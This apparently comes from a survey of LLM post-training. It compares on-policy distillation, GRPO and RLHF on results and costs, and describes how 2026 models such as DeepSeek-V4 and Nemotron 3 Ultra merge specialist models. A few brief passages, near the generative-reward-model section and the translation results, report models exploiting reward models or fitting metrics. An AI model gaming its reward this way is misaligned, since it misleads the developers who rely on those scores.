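Students distilled from an outside teacher did better than students trained with GRPO on subjects left out of the training. After training only on code, students of Qwen3-32B scored 33% to 34% in mathematics, depending on the code dataset, while GRPO students scored 21% to 25%. The distilled students did about as well in mathematics as students trained on it directly with GRPO. Distillation from an outside teacher therefore seems to transfer general habits of reasoning, even when the student improves slowly on the task it is trained on. A developer who wants a broad model may value this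 transfer more than a few extra points on code.

Distillation from an outside teacher beat GRPO in one setting, where the student wrote only one answer per prompt. GRPO can't work with a single answer because it compares each answer with the group average, but a teacher can score each answer separately. Liu and colleagues kept the total number of answers the same and made eight times as many updates. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 47.7% in mathematics and the 8-billion-parameter student reached 50.6%, both above GRPO at equal compute.

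This exception weakens the main result, because giving both methods eight answers per prompt makes distillation spend compute on extra answers that only GRPO needs. On code, however, distillation with one answer per prompt stopped at 32% to 36%, still more than 10 points behind GRPO. The advantage in mathematics also disappeared when the student trained on several subjects at once.

Wang, Li and colleagues also compared group sizes in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their teacher was a version of Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, and their student was Qwen3-4B. Distillation worked about equally well with one, four or eight answers per prompt, which suggests that the extra answers are mostly wasted compute. Distillation improved the student quickly and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning improved it more slowly but for longer, so which method performs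 better can depend on when the researchers stop training.

### When the teacher is the student after reinforcement learning

The largest compute savings come from distilling a model trained with reinforcement learning back into its own base model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for the original base model. Distillation reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. The lab estimated that it used 50 to 100 times less compute in total, because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. When the student trained on a single calculus problem, with 256 answers per step, it approximately matched its teacher on AIME after 20 steps.

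Liu and colleagues found savings of the same order. GRPO had taken 10.1 EFLOP to bring the 4-billion-parameter base model to 33.9%. Distilling the trained model into a fresh copy of the base took 1.62 EFLOP with eight answers per prompt and 0.2 EFLOP with one, a fiftyfold saving. With an 8-billion-parameter student, distillation took about 1 EFLOP to reach a score that had taken GRPO 27.9 EFLOP. The method also worked on code and with Olmo-3-7B, an instruction-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI. The Olmo student scored 51%, higher than its teacher's 40%, and Liu and colleagues don't know why.

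These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. A developer who uses 10.1 EFLOP on GRPO already has a model that scores 33.9%, and using another 0.2 EFLOP to distill it into a second model gains nothing on a single subject. Distillation becomes useful when a developer has trained separate specialist models and wants to combine them into one.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the fiftyfold reduction in compute to search, which it argues uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning. The model tries many small variations on what it already does, and training keeps the ones that work. Distillation skips the search and trains the model to copy a strategy that has already been found. If this is right, a developer can avoid the search only when someone else has already done it.

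A teacher of this kind also has weights close to the student's. Liu and colleagues measured how far each model had moved from the 4-billion-parameter base, averaged over its weight matrices. The distance was 1.33 for the GRPO version and 162 for the ordinary Qwen3-4B, which had gone through Alibaba's full post-training. A student distilled from Qwen3-4B had moved only 3.76 by the end of training. The researchers suggest that on-policy training changes the weights too little for the student to reach such a distant teacher with a realistic amount of compute. This is plausible, but models with quite different weights can behave alike, and a distant teacher was still useful in the runs with one answer per prompt.

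### Why the results conflict

The students differed in their earlier training. The Qwen team's student had already been trained on larger models' answers, and Thinking Machines Lab's had gone through SFT on answers from QwQ-32B. Most of Liu and colleagues' students were base models, which are prone to the runaway repetition that Cui and colleagues found with a similar pair of Qwen models.

SFT doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Liu and colleagues also tried it. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on OpenThoughts 3 brought it to 51.0% in mathematics. GRPO then raised that score to 57.7% within about 40 EFLOP, whereas distillation from either Qwen3-32B or QwQ-32B lowered it to about 36%, even though QwQ-32B had written the answers in the SFT data.

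They also ran a test with Thinking Machines Lab's training software, using Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and its base model, after SFT, as the student. After 40 steps, the GRPO version scored 54% on AIME 2024 and the distilled version scored 1%. Almost all the distilled model's answers hit the length limit. This doesn't refute the lab's original experiment, which used other models and a different SFT checkpoint, but it shows that the recipe is not yet dependable when the models change.

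Overlong answers account for much of the damage in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With outside teachers, the 4-billion-parameter student wrote 28,000 to 30,000 tokens per test answer, more than twice as many as the teachers. In one set of 500 answers, 64% contained a repeating loop, compared with 17% after GRPO. The training limit of 7,168 tokens may have contributed, because the teachers' answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the student would rarely have reached a proper ending. But the code runs also went badly, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

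Liu and colleagues tested only the plain method with reverse KL. They acknowledge that using other divergences, or combining the teacher's scores with a reward for correct answers, might narrow the gap. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't give the answer lengths or the number of answers per prompt used in its comparison, so nobody outside Alibaba can check whether the two methods had comparable settings.

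The studies also measure compute in different ways. A model writes an answer one token at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle, whereas a teacher can score all the tokens of a finished answer at once. A count of operations treats the two alike and so overstates the GPU time the teacher needs. GPU-hours capture the difference, but they also depend on the hardware and on how well each team tunes its software. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports both, using GPU-hours to include overheads such as moving data. Its researchers limited training to 60 steps so that full on-policy distillation of an 8-billion-parameter student would fit into a week on eight A100 GPUs, or 1,344 GPU-hours.

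The choice of unit explains only a small part of the conflict. Excluding the teacher's scoring would reduce the compute for distilling a 32-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student by only a factor of 2.6. On code, that distillation used more than 100 times as much compute as GRPO and still scored lower.

The budgets differ by much more. If each of the Qwen team's GPUs sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second, 17,920 GPU-hours would come to about 6,500 EFLOP and 1,800 GPU-hours to about 650. Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs used tens of EFLOP at most. They may have measured the early gains of reinforcement learning, which take little compute, while the Qwen team measured later gains that take much more. The compute estimate is rough, and Wang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning keeps improving for longer is evidence against this explanation.

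Finally, none of the headline savings includes the cost of training the teacher. If T is that cost, and R and D are the costs of reinforcement learning and distillation for one student, distillation is cheaper overall for n students when:

T + n × D < n × R

In the Qwen team's comparison, distilling the 8-billion-parameter model took 16,120 fewer GPU-hours than reinforcement learning (R − D). Alibaba distilled six smaller Qwen3 models, so if each had saved as much, the total would be about 97,000 GPU-hours. Distillation would then have used less compute overall if training the teachers took less than that. Alibaba wanted the large models as products anyway, so using them as teachers added little compute. For a developer without a suitable teacher, the compute needed to train one (T) can determine which method uses less.

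### Preference tasks

None of these experiments compares distillation with RLHF, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* has some indirect evidence on preference tasks. The last training stage for the large models covered more than 20 kinds of task, with some rewards coming from a reward model trained on human preferences. During this stage, Qwen3-32B's score on Arena-Hard, the test of difficult user requests, rose from 89.4 to 93.8. The smaller models skipped this stage and learned from the large ones instead.

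| | Arena-Hard | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, distilled | 91.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | 85.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | 76.6 | 61.1 |

Distillation can therefore give a student much of what its teacher gained from human preferences, at least when the student isn't too small. But the Qwen team didn't train a 14-billion-parameter model with RLHF for comparison, so we can't tell from the scores which method would have worked better or cost less.

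Thinking Machines Lab had a similar result with instruction following. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on company documents, mixed with some chat data, lowered its score on a standard test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83%, and the model kept the new knowledge. The lab didn't test whether reinforcement learning could have done the same.

Chen and colleagues' SPIN outperformed DPO, but this doesn't settle the question either, because GPT-4 had judged the comparisons used for DPO and most of the benchmarks had definite answers.

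A direct test would train one copy of a student with RLHF, distil a teacher into another copy with the same compute, and have people compare the answers blind. The translation experiment in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), by Han, Gao and colleagues at Xiaomi, comes closer to this than the mathematics and code tests do, because a translation has no single correct answer. The team used GRPO to improve models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters that translate between 46 languages. The reward was the average score from two quality-estimation models that agree closely with human judges, or zero if the translation was in the wrong language. The team then averaged the weights from before and after GRPO. Separately, they distilled the finished 12-billion-parameter model into the two smaller ones.

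| Student | After SFT | After distillation | After GRPO and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 76.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| 4 billion parameters | 83.3 | 85.4 | 85.9 |

The scores come from XCOMET, one of the two quality models. Distillation improved the smaller student about half as much as GRPO did, and the larger student about five-sixths as much. For the larger student, adding the teacher's scores to the GRPO reward only matched GRPO alone.

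Han and colleagues had also used XCOMET as half of the reward, so this test favours the models trained with GRPO. On spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, the two methods were practically tied. Both scored 30.5 with the smaller student, while with the larger one distillation scored 34.2 and GRPO 34.0. Part of GRPO's lead on XCOMET may therefore come from fitting the metric rather than translating better, the same problem that makes gains from RLHF hard to measure.

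## What each route costs in money

At GPU rental prices from late November 2026, Alibaba's 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would cost about $53,000, and its 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation would cost about $5,300. Developers also pay for preference comparisons, answers from teacher models, training problems and failed runs, and any of these can cost more than the GPUs.

Suppose a developer wants to improve an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that is free to download. The developer rents Nvidia H100s at $2.95 an hour each, the 28 November price in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Each GPU sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

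That rental price is one of several. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same mid-October week. The cloud provider Nebius has charged $4.50 since 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. A developer renting from Nebius would pay about 50% more per GPU-hour than at the first price.

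### RLHF

Lambert estimates that one comparison costs from $1 to more than $10 when a person makes it, and less than a cent when an AI model does. At those rates, 50,000 comparisons would cost from $50,000 to more than $500,000 with people, and less than $500 with a model.

Lambert's AI figure is for 2024 models like GPT-4o, and current models can be much cheaper. Suppose a judge model reads 2,200 tokens, enough for a prompt and two long letters, and writes a 500-token critique. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written for its V4.1 Flash model outside peak hours. At those prices, one comparison costs about $0.0006 and 50,000 cost about $32.

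Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Buying more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove bias, so a developer can't fix cheap AI labels by buying ten times as many.

Human comparisons are also hard to buy in small amounts. Lambert's *Lecture 8* puts a typical contract, delivered in several batches, at about $500,000, which would buy 50,000 comparisons at $10 each. But the buyer discards much of the work from the first batches, because the instructions are still being worked out with the vendor. If a fifth of all the comparisons are discarded, the usable ones cost $12.50 each. Vendors are short of supply and favour big budgets and well-known names, so a small laboratory may not get the $1 price. Contracts often forbid releasing the data, which stops developers from sharing the cost.

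Having several people judge each sample multiplies the cost of labelling. Three to five people judged each of the 40,476 samples in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. At $10 a judgement, the labelling would cost between $1.2 million and $2 million, and $10 may be low for judges with science degrees.

In RLHF, compute costs far less than paying people. PPO with four 8-billion-parameter models takes about 22 operations per parameter for each token: 10 for the model being trained, 2 each for the starting model and the reward model, and 8 for the critic. With four 1,000-token answers to each of 100,000 prompts, the total is 70 EFLOP, or about 200 GPU-hours. GPUs are inefficient when generating text, so it is safer to budget for 1,000 GPU-hours, which cost $2,950. Training the reward model adds about $40.

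Some comparisons cost almost nothing even without an AI judge. In Lambert's example, a model describes the ocean twice, once with an instruction to write only in lower case and once without it. A short program checks which answer is all in lower case, and that answer becomes the preferred one. This works only for instructions that code can check, so it can't replace the people who judge letters.

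### Distillation

OpenThoughts 3 contains about 10 billion tokens, a reasonable size for teaching a small model to reason. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's open-weight, 552-billion-parameter V4.1 Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and twice that at peak. Generating 10 billion tokens therefore costs $6,000 off-peak or $12,000 at peak. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* for early September listed only seven peak hours each weekday, and training data can be generated outside them.

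The developer could instead run an open model on rented GPUs. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the GPUs are always in full use, or $1,200 to $3,500 for 10 billion tokens. Under Ornn's more realistic assumptions, the range is $2,900 to $9,800, which includes DeepSeek's $6,000. Running the teacher on rented GPUs therefore saves money only if the developer can keep them busy.

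Ornn also finds that the cheapest open model at a given level of ability completes a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. At that ratio, the same data from a closed teacher would cost about $30,000, and the provider might hide the reasoning traces.

Fine-tuning takes six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over 10 billion tokens takes 480 EFLOP, or 1,333 GPU-hours. Three passes cost $11,800, nearly twice as much as the teacher's tokens, and bring the total to $17,800. By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues used 7 GPU-hours to train on the thousand examples in *s1*, which would cost $21, not counting the cost of generating the traces with Gemini.

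On-policy distillation would add $5,300 if it took 1,800 GPU-hours, as it did for Alibaba, and if that count includes the GPUs running the teacher. Alibaba's student model had already trained on finished answers, so a developer starting without that training would pay for both stages, about $23,100 in total.

### RLVR

Alibaba's reinforcement learning run used 17,920 GPU-hours, which cost $52,900, but the amount of training can vary widely between runs. Liu and colleagues at Salesforce used tens of EFLOP at most for GRPO on models of similar size. Forty EFLOP would take about 110 GPU-hours and cost $330, or perhaps a few times that with idle time included. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $295,000.

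Counting operations can badly underestimate the bill, because GPUs in reinforcement learning spend much of their time idle or doing work that is thrown away. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks, with 192 GPUs generating answers and 64 updating the weights. The 64 training GPUs were still idle 30% of the time. The run started more rollouts than it needed so that slow ones wouldn't hold up training, and it discarded 60% of them. In a second run, with the open model GLM-5, the training GPUs were idle 74% of the time.

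The checker costs almost nothing for mathematics. For code, each rollout needs at least one sandbox, an isolated environment where the model's program can run without damaging anything. A sandbox with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory costs about $0.066 an hour at Nebius's October prices. Suppose training uses a million rollouts and discards 60% of those it starts, as Chen and colleagues did. It would then start 2.5 million rollouts, and running each in a sandbox for one minute would cost $2,750 in total. At ten minutes each, which is plausible for an agent repairing a large program, the total would be $27,500.

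Sandboxes can also waste expensive GPU time. When Chen and colleagues ran 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. They reduced the number to 96, which meant the GPUs generated answers inefficiently, and later found that a limit on their account had caused the problem.

Problems are free if a suitable open collection exists. If not, people have to write them, and each new programming task needs a description, a working environment and tests that reject wrong solutions. Assuming each task takes one hour at $50 an hour, 2,000 tasks cost $100,000. That is more than the GPUs cost, even though people don't judge any of the model's answers.

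### The totals, and what they leave out

| Route | People or teacher's tokens | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, human comparisons at $1 | $50,000 | $3,000 | $53,000 |
| RLHF, human comparisons at $10 | $500,000 | $3,000 | $503,000 |
| RLHF, AI comparisons | under $500 | $3,000 | under $3,500 |
| Distillation on finished answers | $6,000 | $11,800 | $17,800 |
| On-policy distillation, as a second stage | – | $5,300 | $5,300 |
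| RLVR, existing problems | – | $55,600 | $55,600 |
| RLVR, 2,000 new problems | $100,000 | $55,600 | $155,600 |

The RLHF budgets pay for better everyday writing, such as letters to landlords, while the RLVR budgets pay for better math and code. The RLVR figures apply to a student model that has already learned from a teacher model's finished answers, as Alibaba's had.

Including staff costs would change the cost ratios between methods more than any choice of GPU price. Three engineers working for two months at an assumed $25,000 a month each cost $150,000. RLVR on existing problems costs 3.1 times as much as distillation on finished answers when staff are left out, but only 1.2 times as much when they are included. For a small team, the cheapest method may well be the one its engineers can get working soonest.

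Failed runs raise the total cost most when computing is the main expense. Suppose a developer needs ten full runs to get one good model. The same human comparisons can be used for all ten, so RLHF at $10 a comparison rises from $503,000 to about $530,000. RLVR on existing problems rises from $55,600 to $556,000 and becomes the most expensive route. Ten full runs is a pessimistic assumption, since developers can test recipes on shorter runs, but budgeting for only one successful run always understates the cost of the most GPU-dependent method relative to the others.

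### Published training costs

The version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in *Nature* gives a training cost of $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU hours at $2 an hour on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. Of this, $202,000 was for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the SFT data and $82,000 for the rest of DeepSeek-R1's training. At $2.95 an hour, the total would be $434,000. Neither total includes staff, earlier experiments or the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 gives about $5.6 million for the final training run, also at $2 an hour and excluding earlier research.

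*Olmo 3* (2025) estimates a cost of $2.75 million, mostly for pretraining, based on about 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate excludes salaries and the cost of training the Qwen models that wrote some of Olmo's post-training data. The Allen Institute for AI later continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. At the November price, that extension alone would cost $333,000, about six times the GPU budget for the 8-billion-parameter model.

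In 2024, Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimated from the Llama 2 figures and industry rumours that Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data. The estimate covered only the final model and excluded GPUs and possibly much of the experimentation. Dividing it by Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons gives $7 to $14 per comparison. That agrees with Lambert's price range, but both estimates are Lambert's, so the agreement isn't independent support for the range.

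Meta's preference data would thus have cost at least 34 times as much as DeepSeek-R1's reported training. Much of that gap arises because DeepSeek reported GPU time, while Interconnects estimated payments for labels. The $294,000 also excludes the human work that went into DeepSeek's problems, answer keys and software tests.

### Spreading the teacher's cost

Distillation is cheap in the worked budget because DeepSeek had already paid to train the teacher. A developer who has to train one needs enough students to share its cost. Solving the earlier break-even condition for the number of students n gives:

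n > T / (R − D)

Here T is the teacher's cost and R − D is what distillation saves per student, which was 16,120 GPU-hours in Alibaba's comparison. When every cost is GPU time, the rental price cancels out, so hours are enough:

| What the developer pays for | Teacher's cost in GPU-hours | Students needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the teacher is open-weight | 0 | 1 |
| Post-training like DeepSeek-R1's, on an existing base model | 147,000 | 10 |
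| The same, plus pretraining like DeepSeek-V3's | 2,935,000 | 183 |

Distillation, otherwise the cheaper method, would cost $439,000 for a single student if the teacher had no other use. That is about eight times the $52,900 cost of reinforcement learning on the student directly.

A company that also sells its large models doesn't have to charge their whole cost to the students. If it assigns 5% of the cost of a DeepSeek-scale model to distillation and recovers the rest from customers, the number of students needed falls from 183 to 10, though few developers need even ten different students.

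A smaller teacher also lowers the number of students needed to recover its training cost. If the teacher has 8 billion parameters and took the same 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning as Alibaba's student, two students are enough. They have to be different from the teacher, because otherwise the developer could copy its weights.

Sharing a teacher pays off after fewer students when human labour is the main cost. Suppose comparisons cost $5 each and every model would otherwise need its own 50,000, so RLHF costs $253,000 per student. Training one larger teacher on a single set of comparisons might cost $280,000, including $30,000 for compute. Distilling it costs another $17,800 per student, so distillation is cheaper overall once there are two students. The saving shrinks if one set of comparisons can train several models directly, as HelpSteer3 suggests it sometimes can. Also, nobody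 has shown that the distilled students would write equally good letters.

### Token prices, GPU prices and wages

Models are getting cheaper for what they can do, though token prices have fallen less than peak prices suggest. In 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for its reasoning model. V4.1 Flash costs $1.20 at peak times, 45% less. But the 2025 price list also included a night-time discount of up to 75%, which would have brought the price to about $0.55, slightly below today's off-peak price of $0.60. Developers now get a much stronger teacher model for roughly the same money.

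The price of a given level of ability can also drop suddenly. In early September 2026, V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's larger model, cost $1.98 per million output tokens off-peak, so 10 billion tokens cost $19,800. A few days later, DeepSeek announced that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash and charge Flash's lower price, because outside tests had found V4.1 Flash better. The same 10 billion tokens now cost $6,000.

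GPU rental prices have been less predictable. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the H100's hourly price fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and Nebius raised its price again in October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* has since reported a sudden surplus, so the increase may not last. The cost of RLVR depends far more on GPU rental prices than on token prices.

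Lambert describes the cost of human labour as roughly flat. The cost of useful labour may even rise, because a better model needs better judges and harder problems. In the GLM-5 run, the model got an average of 55% of the problems right on every attempt and learned nothing from them. A developer who had paid for those problems would need to commission harder ones, probably from more expensive experts. If token prices halved, the cost of distillation on finished answers would fall from $17,800 to $14,800, while 50,000 human comparisons at $10 each would still cost $500,000.

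## Pipelines that combine reinforcement learning and distillation

Distilling a GRPO-trained model back into its base model becomes worthwhile when a developer has several such models, each good at something different, and wants one model with all their skills. Developers built several of the large open-weight models of 2026 this way, training a specialist for each domain with reinforcement learning and then merging the specialists by on-policy distillation.

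### From one pipeline to many specialists

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, using a single reward model for all kinds of requests. Once programs could supply much of the reward, the number of separate training tasks grew, and developers had to choose whether to train on them in turn or together.

Before the Nemotron 3 family, NVIDIA trained its models on each kind of task in a separate stage. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a switch to training on all of them at once. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA kept this joint run for most tasks, because mixing them helps prevent one skill from getting worse while another improves. It moved software engineering to a later stage, followed by RLHF, because repairing a program takes a model much longer than solving an equation and would have delayed the other tasks. Two months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*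 (2026) describes the joint run as a preliminary step, followed by training more than ten specialist models and two rounds of merging. Lambert credits the electronics company Xiaomi with the first technical report on this kind of recipe, for its model MiMo-V2-Flash.

### Why a joint run falls short

NVIDIA made the change mainly because joint training diluted the training on each task. Each update in Ultra's joint run used 8,192 rollouts, 16 for each of 512 prompts. NVIDIA lists about 15 kinds of task, so an even split would give each one about 34 prompts, and any prompts that the model always or never solves provide no training signal under GRPO.

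Skills can also interfere with each other because they share the same weights. Suppose an update for letters teaches the model to be brief. If the model then also shortens its working on sums such as 17 × 6 + 4, it gets fewer of them right. Another update can lengthen the working again, but it may make the letters worse. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this a see-saw effect in *MOPD*.

The team, from Xiaomi and Peking University, tested six ways of combining mathematics, instruction following and software engineering in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Every method started from the same SFT checkpoint. For each domain, they measured how much of the specialist's gain the combined model achieved:

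Normalised score = ( combined model − starting model ) / ( specialist − starting model )

The starting model solved 35.8% of the software engineering tasks, the specialist 51.2% and the model merged by distillation 50.4%. The merged model's normalised score is its 14.6-point gain over the starting model divided by the specialist's 15.4-point gain, or 0.95.

| Method | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
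| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 0.94 |
| Joint RL on all three domains | 0.88 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.86 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| RL on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

When the team trained the domains one after another, mathematics came second, lost accuracy during the software engineering stage and ended with only 57% of its specialist's gain. Distillation's lead over joint RL looks smaller in percentage points, at 0.2 in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. Those differences would hardly justify rebuilding a pipeline if accuracy were the only benefit.

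Separate runs also let teams at a large laboratory work independently. A mathematics run needs an answer checker, a software engineering run needs thousands of sandboxes, and each works best with its own learning rate and answer length. If a run fails, its team can restart it without disturbing the others.

### DeepSeek-V4 step by step

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Their post-training mostly follows that of the previous model, V3.2, but DeepSeek replaced the whole mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation.

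DeepSeek first trains specialists for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, by fine-tuning the base model on examples from that domain and then applying GRPO with the domain's own prompts and rewards. It also trains different specialists for three levels of reasoning effort by varying the penalty for long answers and the amount of text the model can use. Users can therefore choose whether the released model answers at once or reasons at length.

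A single student then learns from more than ten of these specialists:

Loss = w₁ × KL( student, specialist 1 ) + w₂ × KL( student, specialist 2 ) + …

Each term is the reverse KL divergence on text the student has written, and each weight w reflects how important DeepSeek considers that specialist. The student learns from the specialist that suits the prompt, so the mathematics specialist would score its attempts at 17 × 6 + 4, and a different specialist would score the letters it writes.

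DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because it considers the usual estimate from one sampled token too noisy and often unstable. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, a single position would take 200 kilobytes and a 100,000-token answer 20 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stores only the teacher's last internal state at each position and recomputes the probabilities from it. A state of 7,000 numbers would take about a fourteenth of the space.

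NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion with Ultra, where matching the whole vocabulary, or only the most likely tokens, didn't improve on the single-token method and was consistently worse on some agent tasks. NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's full probabilities are unreliable on text the teacher would rarely write. Li, Zuo and colleagues had found little difference between using one token and many, so DeepSeek's extra engineering may not be necessary for everyone.

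### Generative reward models

For tasks that a program can't mark, DeepSeek-V4's pipeline uses a generative reward model, which can write a critique before it gives a score, in place of the usual scalar one, which outputs only a number. DeepSeek prepares training prompts with rubrics that set out what a good answer should contain, and the reward model judges the answers. For the boiler letter, its critique might say that the tenant names the fault and stays polite but doesn't ask for a repair date, and it might give the letter two points out of three.

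DeepSeek has the model in training judge most of its own outputs, and applies reinforcement learning to both its judging and its writing. Better reasoning can then improve its judging too. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this works better than the older approach while using only a small, varied set of human annotations to show the model what good judgement looks like.

As with Meta's self-rewarding models, the judge may share the writer's mistakes, unless a rubric or a human annotation happens to cover them.

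NVIDIA noticed that larger models were more likely to exploit a reward model, particularly one smaller or less capable than themselves. It therefore built the judge for Ultra's chat specialist from Ultra's SFT checkpoint. The judge scores and ranks two answers, and it can follow written principles. NVIDIA changes these principles between rounds of RLHF without retraining the judge. The pipeline uses RLHF mainly to train this one specialist, out of more than ten.

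Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes combining a reward model with language models that judge style. Microsoft found that judges scoring 0, 1 or 2 worked better than judges with finer scales or a separate rubric for each prompt, because the three-point scale was harder to exploit. This is a reason to be cautious about detailed rubrics, at least for style.

### How the recipes differ

Other developers use the same methods in different ways. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, and Z.ai, also Chinese, released GLM-5 in February.

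| Model | Training before the merge | How the skills come together |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and GRPO for each domain | On-policy distillation from more than ten specialists |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Shared SFT, then RL specialists in five domains | On-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Shared SFT, joint RL, then more than ten specialists | Two rounds of on-policy distillation |
| Kimi K3 | Shared SFT, then nine RL specialists | On-policy distillation |
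| GLM-5 | RL for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, in turn | On-policy distillation from earlier stages |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Three RL specialists | SFT on the specialists' answers, then light RL |

Ma and colleagues' merged version of MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, matched or beat the specialists on five of seven tests. It fell 2.2 points short on instruction following and 0.8 points short on software engineering.

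In the second round, NVIDIA trains new specialists from the merged model, keeps some of the old ones and merges them all again. For skills that no specialist covers, the model from the joint run is the teacher, which helps the student keep what it already knew.

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks at several levels of effort. Diogenes / Oratis, in the study notes *Kimi K3*, count nine specialists, one for each combination of domain and effort. Training separate specialists for different levels of effort, as DeepSeek also does, makes sense because the rewards conflict. A penalty that trains a model to answer quickly would discourage the long reasoning that another user is willing to wait for.

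Z.ai trained GLM-5 on its tasks in sequence instead of training parallel specialists. Training in sequence risks the kind of forgetting that Ma and colleagues saw in mathematics, so Z.ai used distillation from earlier stages of the same model to restore abilities the model had lost.

Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1, a model with about a trillion parameters, without on-policy merging. It trained specialist models for science and mathematics, for agent tasks, and for helpfulness and safety, then fine-tuned a single model on a filtered sample of their answers. Science, mathematics and coding made up 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, while helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples and only 2% of the tokens. Balancing the number of examples mattered, but the imbalance in tokens did no harm in practice. A short RL stage then improved safety and style, but it had to include some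 mathematics and code to keep the model's reasoning from slowly getting worse.

Microsoft AI did not distill from other companies' models because it held that imitated ability is not robust enough for long RL training. Its own pipeline still depends on distillation to combine its specialist models. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, SFT on specialists' answers gave less even results than on-policy distillation and recovered only 65% of the gain in software engineering, but their SFT model had no further RL to make up the difference.

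### Uneven skills after merging

Merging transfers some skills better than others. NVIDIA measured this for Ultra with the same kind of normalised score, comparing the model from the joint run with both the specialists and the final model.

| Test | After joint RL | Specialist | After merging | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
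| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

On Terminal-Bench, the merged model beat its specialist, and NVIDIA thinks the merged model learned useful skills from the office-work specialist. The specialist behind the poor result on Humanity's Last Exam had trained on about 40 billion tokens, mostly written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student had never seen that text and would seldom attempt the same reasoning, so the teacher had little of that reasoning to score.

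NVIDIA first fine-tuned the student briefly on the specialists' data to bring the models closer. This raised the merged model's score from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPval, a test of office work, and from 33.0 to 44.4 on BrowseComp, but added only 0.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The student seems to need only brief fine-tuning to pick up unfamiliar habits, such as when to use a tool, but far more to learn expert reasoning.

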